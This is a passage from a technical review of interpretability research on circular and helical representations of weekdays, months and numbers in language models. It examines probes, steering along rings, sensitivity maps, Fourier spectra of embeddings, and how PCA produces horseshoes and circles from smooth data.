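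At the last token of a weekday problem such as "Two days from Monday is", the leading principal components showed no circle of answer days. Engels and colleagues therefore regressed the activations on indicators for the starting day and the duration, and subtracted the fitted part. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the top two principal components of what remained showed a clear circle of answer days.

This removal could not have created the circle. The regression never used the answer, and among the 49 problems, each answer occurs once with each starting day and once with each duration. Subtracting the averages for starting days and durations therefore removed nothing that depends only on the answer. It only removed larger patterns that made the circle hard to see. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model may compute the answer using trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition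 do.

### What interventions on the ring can tell

To test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle of starting days, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe to five principal components. They then moved an activation to the ideal point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

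These results show that the plane encodes the day. They are weaker evidence for a ring because, as with the number helix, equidistant points would behave similarly. If a circle were fitted to such points, an activation placed at Monday's point on the circle would give Monday's vector a weight of 0.43, Tuesday's and Sunday's 0.32 each, and the rest 0.08 or less. A model that picks the largest weight would answer correctly. Halfway to Tuesday, Monday and Tuesday would each have a weight of 0.40, so moving around the circle would produce the days in calendar order.

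The five components do little to limit the probe here. A circle fitted to the seven weekdays in shuffled order can average an R² of up to 5/6, or 0.83. For the twelve months, the limit is 5/11, or 0.45. Engels and colleagues compared their intervention with replacing five components, replacing the whole activation, and replacing the activation with its mean. A closer control would be to repeat the intervention with a circle fitted to the days in a shuffled order, as suggested for the number helix.

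The main evidence for a continuous ring has the same problem. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 28 for each answer day and drew a smooth closed curve (a spline) through the seven averages in calendar order. When they moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it along a straight line instead, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days.

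The curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday because Wurgaft and colleagues drew it through the days in order. If the seven points were equidistant, a curve drawn the same way would also pass through the days one by one, and a straight line from Monday to Thursday would also miss the days between them.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along this curve and distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities. For equidistant points, both distances would be proportional to the number of days between two points, so the correlation would again be close to 1.

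A correlation that Wurgaft and colleagues use for contrast is better evidence of a ring. Straight-line distances between the weekday averages correlated at 0.89 with distances along the output curve. Equidistant points could not produce this correlation, because their straight-line distances are all equal, whereas a regular heptagon would give about 0.99 if output distance grew evenly with each day. For the months, the correlation was only 0.53, compared with about 0.97 for a regular twelve-sided polygon. The days therefore lie roughly in a ring at this layer, but the months are further from one.

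### Seven spokes

None of this establishes that the points between the weekdays mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifted the activation toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it toward Tuesday. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (2026) tested this interpretation directly, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim built the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues did, with a smooth curve through seven weekday averages.

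They tested whether activations from natural text ever fall in the gaps between weekdays. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and read the activation at that last token in layer 28. The activations for a single day were widely scattered, with a typical distance from that day's centre of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the ring looked filled in.

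To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final weekday of every excerpt with each of the other six. This gave seven activations for each excerpt, all with the same preceding text. The researchers then subtracted the average of the seven from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters.

Subtracting the average of the seven days removed about 87% of the variance in their scatter. It would have removed one seventh even if the scatter of each day had been unrelated to the others. The preceding text mostly shifts all seven days together and does not rotate them around the ring.

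This method would also improve many other shape analyses, because it separates the effect of the value from the effect of the sentence without a regression. It is limited as a test of continuity because every excerpt ends in one of seven names, so activations between the clusters could only come from the surrounding words.

Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for wording that might move an activation into a gap. With prompts such as "It was 7pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between clock hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Times of day did shift activations around the ring in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases that don't mention time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

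They then tested whether the model uses those shifts. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and they measured the average hour the model predicted. They moved the weekday's activation the same distance in each of three ways.

| Direction of the push | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, halfway to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
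| Off the ring, from "early" toward "late" or the reverse | +1.1 or −1.8 hours |
| A random direction | Less than 0.03 hours |

If the ring represented time continuously, moving halfway from Wednesday to Thursday should shift the prediction by about twelve hours. This move had no more effect than a random push. Pushing in the off-ring direction did change the predicted hour, which is less surprising because that direction comes from real differences between early and late prompts, but it shows that a push of this size is large enough to change the hour.

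Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps in the ring either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved toward the centre of the ring by 21 to 27% but stayed in line with one of the two days. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lined up with that day instead. This pattern was clear for days two or three apart, but neighbouring days were too close together for the two clusters to separate cleanly. The result is therefore less clear for neighbouring days, where a continuous ring would matter most.

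### The sensitivity map

The experiment that gives the paper its title measures how strongly later layers respond to small changes in the activations. Earlier work found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in stable regions, where small changes have little effect on later layers. If the whole ring were meaningful, all of it should be about equally stable.

In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday's activation around the ring at layer 2 and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. This contrast became stronger from layer to layer.

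They also calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation, at points on the ring, inside it and outside it. Its overall size measures how sensitive the layer-28 activation is to a small change in any direction at layer 2. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended inward and outward like the spokes of a wheel. The ratios below compare sensitivity at points on the ring between weekdays with sensitivity at the weekdays.

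| Direction of the push | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction (size of the Jacobian) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Toward or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the weekday averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The contrast is large along the ring but modest in other directions, and in GPT-2 XL it appears almost only with movement along the ring. The staircase is therefore better established than the spokes. One possible explanation is that the name of each day becomes a likely output in turn. When Gupta and colleagues removed those names from the output, the signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained.

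Gupta and colleagues also repeated the test on the arithmetic prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues. Moving the weekday's activation at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while moving the activation at the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly. Gupta and colleagues explain that changes close to the output pass almost directly into the probabilities, while early changes go through many layers that can amplify or suppress them. The comparison changes both the layer and the token, so it does not isolate the effect of depth, but their finding that the steps sharpen from layer to layer supports the explanation.

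They conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle, and that the curve between them has no meaningful intermediate values. They do not regard the circular arrangement as spurious. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes stable regions, which limits what they can prove with the sensitivity map. They also acknowledge that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete because the concept has only seven values.

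### Adding weekdays without rotating

A model may not use a ring to calculate, even when the ring is really present in its activations. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14, around layer 18, and then converts 14 to February.

They showed this by identifying the directions that carry the answer in each task and copying that part of the activation from one task to the other. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a month question into an addition problem exposed the hidden sum in more than 60% of cases, though the model sometimes output 114 instead of 14. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both stand for March and would be the same point on a circle of months.

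Llama's mistakes also fit this account. Most occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as in two months after December, whereas rotating around a circle would be equally easy everywhere. For questions it answered wrongly, the transfer to addition still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so the error often came from converting the number back to a month.

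Setting the 28 addition neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 92% to 41% on weekdays and from 81% to 37% on months. The weekday transfers worked only if Monday counted as 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

They also looked for the circle itself, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. They found it at the weekday's token throughout the network, but at the final token they could not reliably find a circle of answers before layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present at layer 18. A negative result from such a flexible probe is informative, but the probe used only five principal components. In Mistral, the circle of answers became visible only after the starting day and duration were removed, so Llama could also have a faint circle at layer 18. The transfers between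 tasks are stronger evidence about the calculation because they don't depend on whether a probe finds a shape.

This is consistent with the intervention results of Engels and colleagues, because changing Monday to Thursday at the day's own token changes which day the model adds to, whether or not the later calculation uses a circle.

### Ring, points or both

The evidence favours seven separate points in cyclic order. Equidistant points are unlikely, since the days and months appear in calendar order in plots made without using that order. Gupta and colleagues checked every ring they fitted and found that the shortest closed route through the seven averages visited the days in calendar order. If the averages had no order, this would happen by chance once in 360 times, so the check is equivalent to a permutation test with a p-value of 0.003. They found the same order at every layer from 2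 to 28.

It is less clear how far the points are from equidistant. In the clock-time prompts, the two components that contain the ring hold 25% of the variance, but an unknown part of the 55% in the lower components also separates the weekdays. The first harmonic's share of the variance between weekdays could therefore range from near one third, as it would be for equidistant points, to well above it.

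There is little evidence for a continuous ring at the weekday's own token. The effect of steering depends on the layer, with stepwise changes in early layers and smooth changes in late ones. Layer is a less convincing explanation of where the activations lie, because the seven clusters in natural text come from layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth steering, though at a different token. Intermediate activations remain plausible at the answer position, where a model can divide its probability between two days.

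Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B the word "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, which is still some evidence that the gaps are meaningful. The experiments on time of day, uncertainty and final weekdays do not cover such words. A sensitivity map that includes "weekend" would show whether the word has its own stable region, making it an eighth point on the ring, or whether the whole stretch from Saturday to Sunday is stable.

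## Spectral peaks and curves that appear without a usable shape

Some evidence for a shape does not come from a probe. Researchers may find a peak at period 10 in the Fourier spectrum of a model's number embeddings, or see a ring or a spiral when they plot the leading principal components. Neither method fits thousands of weights to labels, so neither can overfit as a probe does. But a peak can appear even when a probe cannot read the last digit of a new number from the same model, and almost any set of smoothly varying vectors will produce a curve.

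### What a Fourier peak measures

A language model starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token, its embedding. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1. The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly the embeddings vary at a frequency ν, in cycles per number:

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

The squared length ‖F(ν)‖² is the power at that frequency, summed over all dimensions of the embedding. A pattern that repeats every T numbers has its power at 1/T and its multiples, so the total power at period T is

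Φ(T) = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖²

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, relate this total to two kinds of scatter. They group the numbers into classes by their remainder after division by T, so that for T = 10 one class is 3, 13, 23 and so on. The between-class scatter S_B is the covariance of the T class averages. The within-class scatter S_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their own class average. The factor exp(−2πiℓn/T) is the same for every number in a class, so the numbers affect Φ(T) only through their class average. When T divides N, this leads to

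Φ(T) = N × trace(S_B)

and the power at all other nonzero frequencies adds up to N × trace(S_W). Φ(T) as a share of the total is therefore the encoding R² of a fit with a separate mean for each remainder. For T = 10 and the numbers 0 to 999, shuffling the numbers would give an average share of 9/999, or 0.009.

Researchers seldom judge a spectrum by that share. They look for a peak, which only requires more power at 1/T than at neighbouring frequencies.

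### A peak without separate classes

Fu and colleagues prove that if Φ(T) is zero, no linear probe can tell the remainders apart better than chance. But they also prove that Φ(T) can be arbitrarily large while every linear probe stays very close to chance.

The proof of the first part covers only probes that rely on differences between class averages. Suppose the embeddings of 0, 2 and 4 are −1, −1 and 2, and those of 1, 3 and 5 are all 0. Both averages are 0, so Φ(2) is zero, but a boundary at −0.5 classifies five of the six numbers correctly. Logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues use, would still fail to separate the classes here, because weights of zero minimize its loss.

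The theorem requires only some power at the period, not a visible peak, and a probe can amplify even a very small amount of power. The bump code described earlier has no peak at period 10, but a linear probe can decode the period-10 circle, and therefore the last digit, from it almost perfectly.

For the second part, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single dimension:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

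Here r is the remainder of n after division by T, and m is the number of complete blocks of T below n. For n = 37 and T = 10, r is 7 and m is 3. Increasing A moves the class averages apart, and increasing B spreads out the numbers within each class. With N = 1,000 and A = 5, the between-class scatter is A²(T² − 1)/12 = 206.25, so Φ(10) is 206,250 whatever the value of B.

| B | Within-class scatter | Between-class share of variance | Power at 1/10 relative to its neighbours | Best linear accuracy |
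|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 2.8 million | 100% |
| 31 | 800,753 | 0.0003 | 2.6 | 10.9% |
| 50 | 2,083,125 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 10.9% |

With B = 0.03, the ten classes form ten tight clusters on the line. With B = 31, the class averages are still 5 apart, but each class now spans 3,069 units, and the numbers 10, 7 and 11 are neighbors at 31, 35 and 36. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, and any long interval contains every remainder about equally often, so the classifier gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right.

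The peak at B = 31 is 2.6 times as high as its neighbours, even though the remainder explains far less of the variance than it would if the numbers were shuffled. At B = 50, the embedding is 5n, a straight line. Its Φ(10) is as large as before, but the peak is gone. A large Φ(T) can therefore occur without a visible peak, and neither guarantees that a probe will work.

The example is extreme because it has only one dimension, so the probe can't avoid the scatter. If the two terms had a dimension each, making the embedding (5r, 31m), a probe could ignore the second coordinate and classify every number correctly. But power is summed over dimensions, so this embedding would have the same spectrum as the one-dimensional version at every frequency except zero. We therefore can't tell from the spectrum whether a code separates the remainders perfectly or barely at all.

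What matters is whether some direction v has a lot of between-class scatter and little within-class scatter. The largest possible value of vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v is known as Fisher's discriminant. Fu and colleagues prove that it lies between

Φ(T) / [N(T − 1) × largest eigenvalue of S_W]

and

Φ(T) / [N × smallest eigenvalue of S_W]

The two bounds are close only if the within-class scatter is similar in all directions. In one of the trained networks, the largest eigenvalue was 8,569 times the smallest, so for T = 10 the bounds differ by a factor of about 77,000.

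### Peaks in every model, separate classes in some

To find out how often peaks and separate classes go together, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Their tokenizer gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. They trained linear probes to predict the remainder and tested them on held-out numbers by ten-fold cross-validation. They report Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100% for perfect classification:

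κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

| System | κ at period 2 | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Chance | Chance |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Chance | Chance |

All four have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The last row uses no model, only a count of how often each number occurs, and its peaks presumably come from people's preference for round numbers. A single count per number could hardly separate ten classes, so its failure is less informative than that of the LSTM, which has 1,024 dimensions. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its Fisher discriminant is about a hundred times smaller. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, which let each layer add to its input as a transformer layer does, κ rose to 85 at period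 2 and 39 at period 10.

They also changed the training signal for the Transformer while keeping everything else the same. Every version had nearly the same peaks.

| Change to training | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number visible to any other number | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
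| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

The swapped version replaces the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts. The numbers keep a natural sequence but lose their connection to the surrounding words, and κ falls by two-thirds. The last row keeps only the overall frequencies, which are enough to produce the peaks but not the classes.

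Here the cross-validated probe is a stricter test than the spectrum, although decoding was the easier test to pass in most of the earlier examples. The probe is stricter because it is scored on held-out numbers. With 1,024 dimensions for 1,000 numbers, a probe scored on its training numbers could fit any labels, including the LSTM's. The spectrum is an encoding measure, but looking for a local peak leaves out the comparison with total variance that usually makes encoding tests strict. The spectrum also depends on the range of numbers, as with GPT-J's fragile period-2 peak.

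A high κ doesn't establish that the shape is a circle, because the unordered digit code would also score 100%. The other periods are a wrong-period control. In the 300-million-parameter models, remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stay near chance, and a finely resolved smooth code would not explain that. The control is less reassuring for the much larger DeepSeek-V3, where κ is 99.9 at period 10 but also 92.0 at period 9 and 84.4 at period 7.

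Fu and colleagues also found that the original Transformer learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the version trained on redrawn numbers. This fits the idea that separate classes help with arithmetic, but redrawing the numbers also removes everything else the model could learn about them from text.

### Why smooth data give curved plots

Principal component plots have a similar problem. They depend only on the dot products between activations, so a pattern in those dot products is enough to produce a shape.

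Take n values on a cycle, and suppose the dot product of two activations depends only on how many steps apart their values are. Write it as g(a − b), with g the same in both directions. The coordinates of the values along each principal component form an eigenvector of the matrix of these dot products (after centring). A cosine that makes k turns around the cycle is such an eigenvector:

Σ_b g(a − b) cos(2πkb/n) = λₖ cos(2πka/n), where λₖ = Σₛ g(s) cos(2πks/n)

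To check this, replace b with a − s and expand the cosine. The terms with sin(2πks/n) cancel because g(s) = g(−s). The sine with k turns also works and has the same λₖ, which sets the variance. So every component can be written as a wave, whatever g is. If g falls smoothly with distance, λₖ is largest for k = 1, and the first two components trace a circle.

On an open range, such as 0 to 99, the first and last values are not neighbours, and the waves no longer come in equal pairs. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for a dot product that decays exponentially. If it is exp(−|a − b|/10), their formulas give:

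| Component | Waves between 0 and 99 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 0.09 |

A plot of the first two components is a horseshoe whose ends bend toward each other. In the plot, 0 and 99 are about half as far apart as 20 and 79, although the two distances are practically equal in the full space. A reader could easily mistake the horseshoe for a cycle that has not quite closed. When similarity decays much more slowly, the first two components approach cos θ and cos 2θ, and since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot approaches a parabola.

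Statisticians have known about this pattern for decades. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace its discovery to David Kendall's work on ordering archaeological finds, and note that psychologists call it the Guttman effect. They used the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives to measure how often each pair disagreed. With a distance that levels off for members who disagree a lot, they got two horseshoes, one per party. Their model places the politicians evenly along a line from left to right. Multidimensional scaling would return that line if the distances were exact, but it produces a horseshoe because only the distances between near neighbours are accurate.

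In neuroscience, the waves are called phantom oscillations, after a 2023 paper by Shinn. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that signals that are smooth, or shifted relative to one another, produce oscillating components even when nothing oscillates. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in genetic maps of human and other populations. Neighbouring groups have similar genes, which creates periodic shapes that researchers can mistake for traces of migration.

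Shifts work slightly differently from smoothness. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) considers neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own small delay τᵢ. For small delays, the response of neuron i is approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

where aᵢ is its strength and z′ the slope of the signal. The slope adds a second component, and plotting a bell curve against its slope gives a closed loop. Units in a language model that respond to a number with slightly different preferred values would do the same.

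Random walks also produce such curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that a long random walk in many dimensions, projected onto any two of its principal components, traces a Lissajous curve, the path of a point oscillating along two perpendicular axes at once. The first component holds about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, so a two-component plot can capture about three-quarters of the variance of a path made of random steps.

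### Telling a phantom from a period

The number of waves in each component is the most useful thing to check.

| Data | Components | First two components |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, open range | A different frequency in each, slowest first | Arch or horseshoe |
| Smooth cycle | Pairs with the same frequency, slowest first | Circle |
| Strong period of 10 in the range 0 to 99 | A pair with ten waves ahead of slower ones | Circle that repeats every ten numbers |

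Only the last row is hard to produce from smoothness alone, because smoothness always puts the low-frequency waves first. The other two rows need smooth control targets rather than shuffled values.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The leading components of the embeddings formed a helix in numerical order. The researchers argue that the helix is not an artifact because the proton embeddings also split into even and odd numbers, which is the fastest alternation possible for whole numbers and one that smoothness would not produce. When they kept only the first few components, the network still predicted most of the binding energy well. This shows that those directions matter, but a smooth curve with no helix could give the same result.

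In a more specific test, they changed the fitted helix and ran the network on the result. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. A plot could not have revealed these effects of the helix's parameters. One weakness is that they fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like a helix.

### A circle of months from word counts

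For months, Karkada and colleagues explain where the smooth similarity comes from. They start with the probability Pᵢⱼ that words i and j occur near each other in text, and the frequencies Pᵢ and Pⱼ of the two words. Their assumption is that for months

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ × C(time between i and j)

so that January and March are related in the same way as June and August. They call this translation symmetry. In 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the months follow it closely, and C falls roughly exponentially with the interval.

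Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, uses only such co-occurrences. In effect, it chooses vectors whose dot products approximate log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). If that quantity depends only on the interval between two months, the derivation for a cycle applies, and the months must lie on a circle with weaker harmonics added. If C decays slowly, the second harmonic has about a quarter of the variance of the first. Karkada and colleagues found the circle in word embeddings computed from these counts and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They left "May" out when computing the components of the word embeddings because its other meaning displaces it. In Gemma, a prompt that made clear that the month was meant moved it back toward the circle.

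The circle doesn't require months to occur near one another. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still showed the months in calendar order. The order comes from other words whose use varies with the season, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

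The same theory explains why a line is so easy to decode from curved embeddings. A linear probe can approximate a ramp by adding up waves, as a Fourier series does. On a cycle, the first ten harmonics give an R² of 0.94, even though none of them is a straight line.

One reading of these results is that the circle is real and not an artifact of the plot, because the dot products themselves have a circular pattern that later layers could use. Karkada and colleagues take this view, writing that representations matter because the model exploits their geometry. They cite work on modular addition and line breaks as examples.

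The other reading is that we can learn nothing from the circle about how a model computes. Word2vec never has to work out which month comes five months after November, yet its months also lie on a circle. Any model that learns which words occur together will probably develop such a circle, whether or not it uses the circle for calendar arithmetic. Both readings can be true of the same model. For example, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of weekdays but answers calendar questions by ordinary addition.

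A word embedding trained on the same text is therefore a useful baseline because it shows how much of a shape co-occurrence alone can produce. In Fu and colleagues' comparison for numbers, word2vec reached a κ of 29.3 at period 10, against 85.4 for the Transformer, so most of the Transformer's separation of last digits goes beyond what word2vec extracts from the same text. They leave open whether weekdays and months can also show spectral peaks without separable classes.
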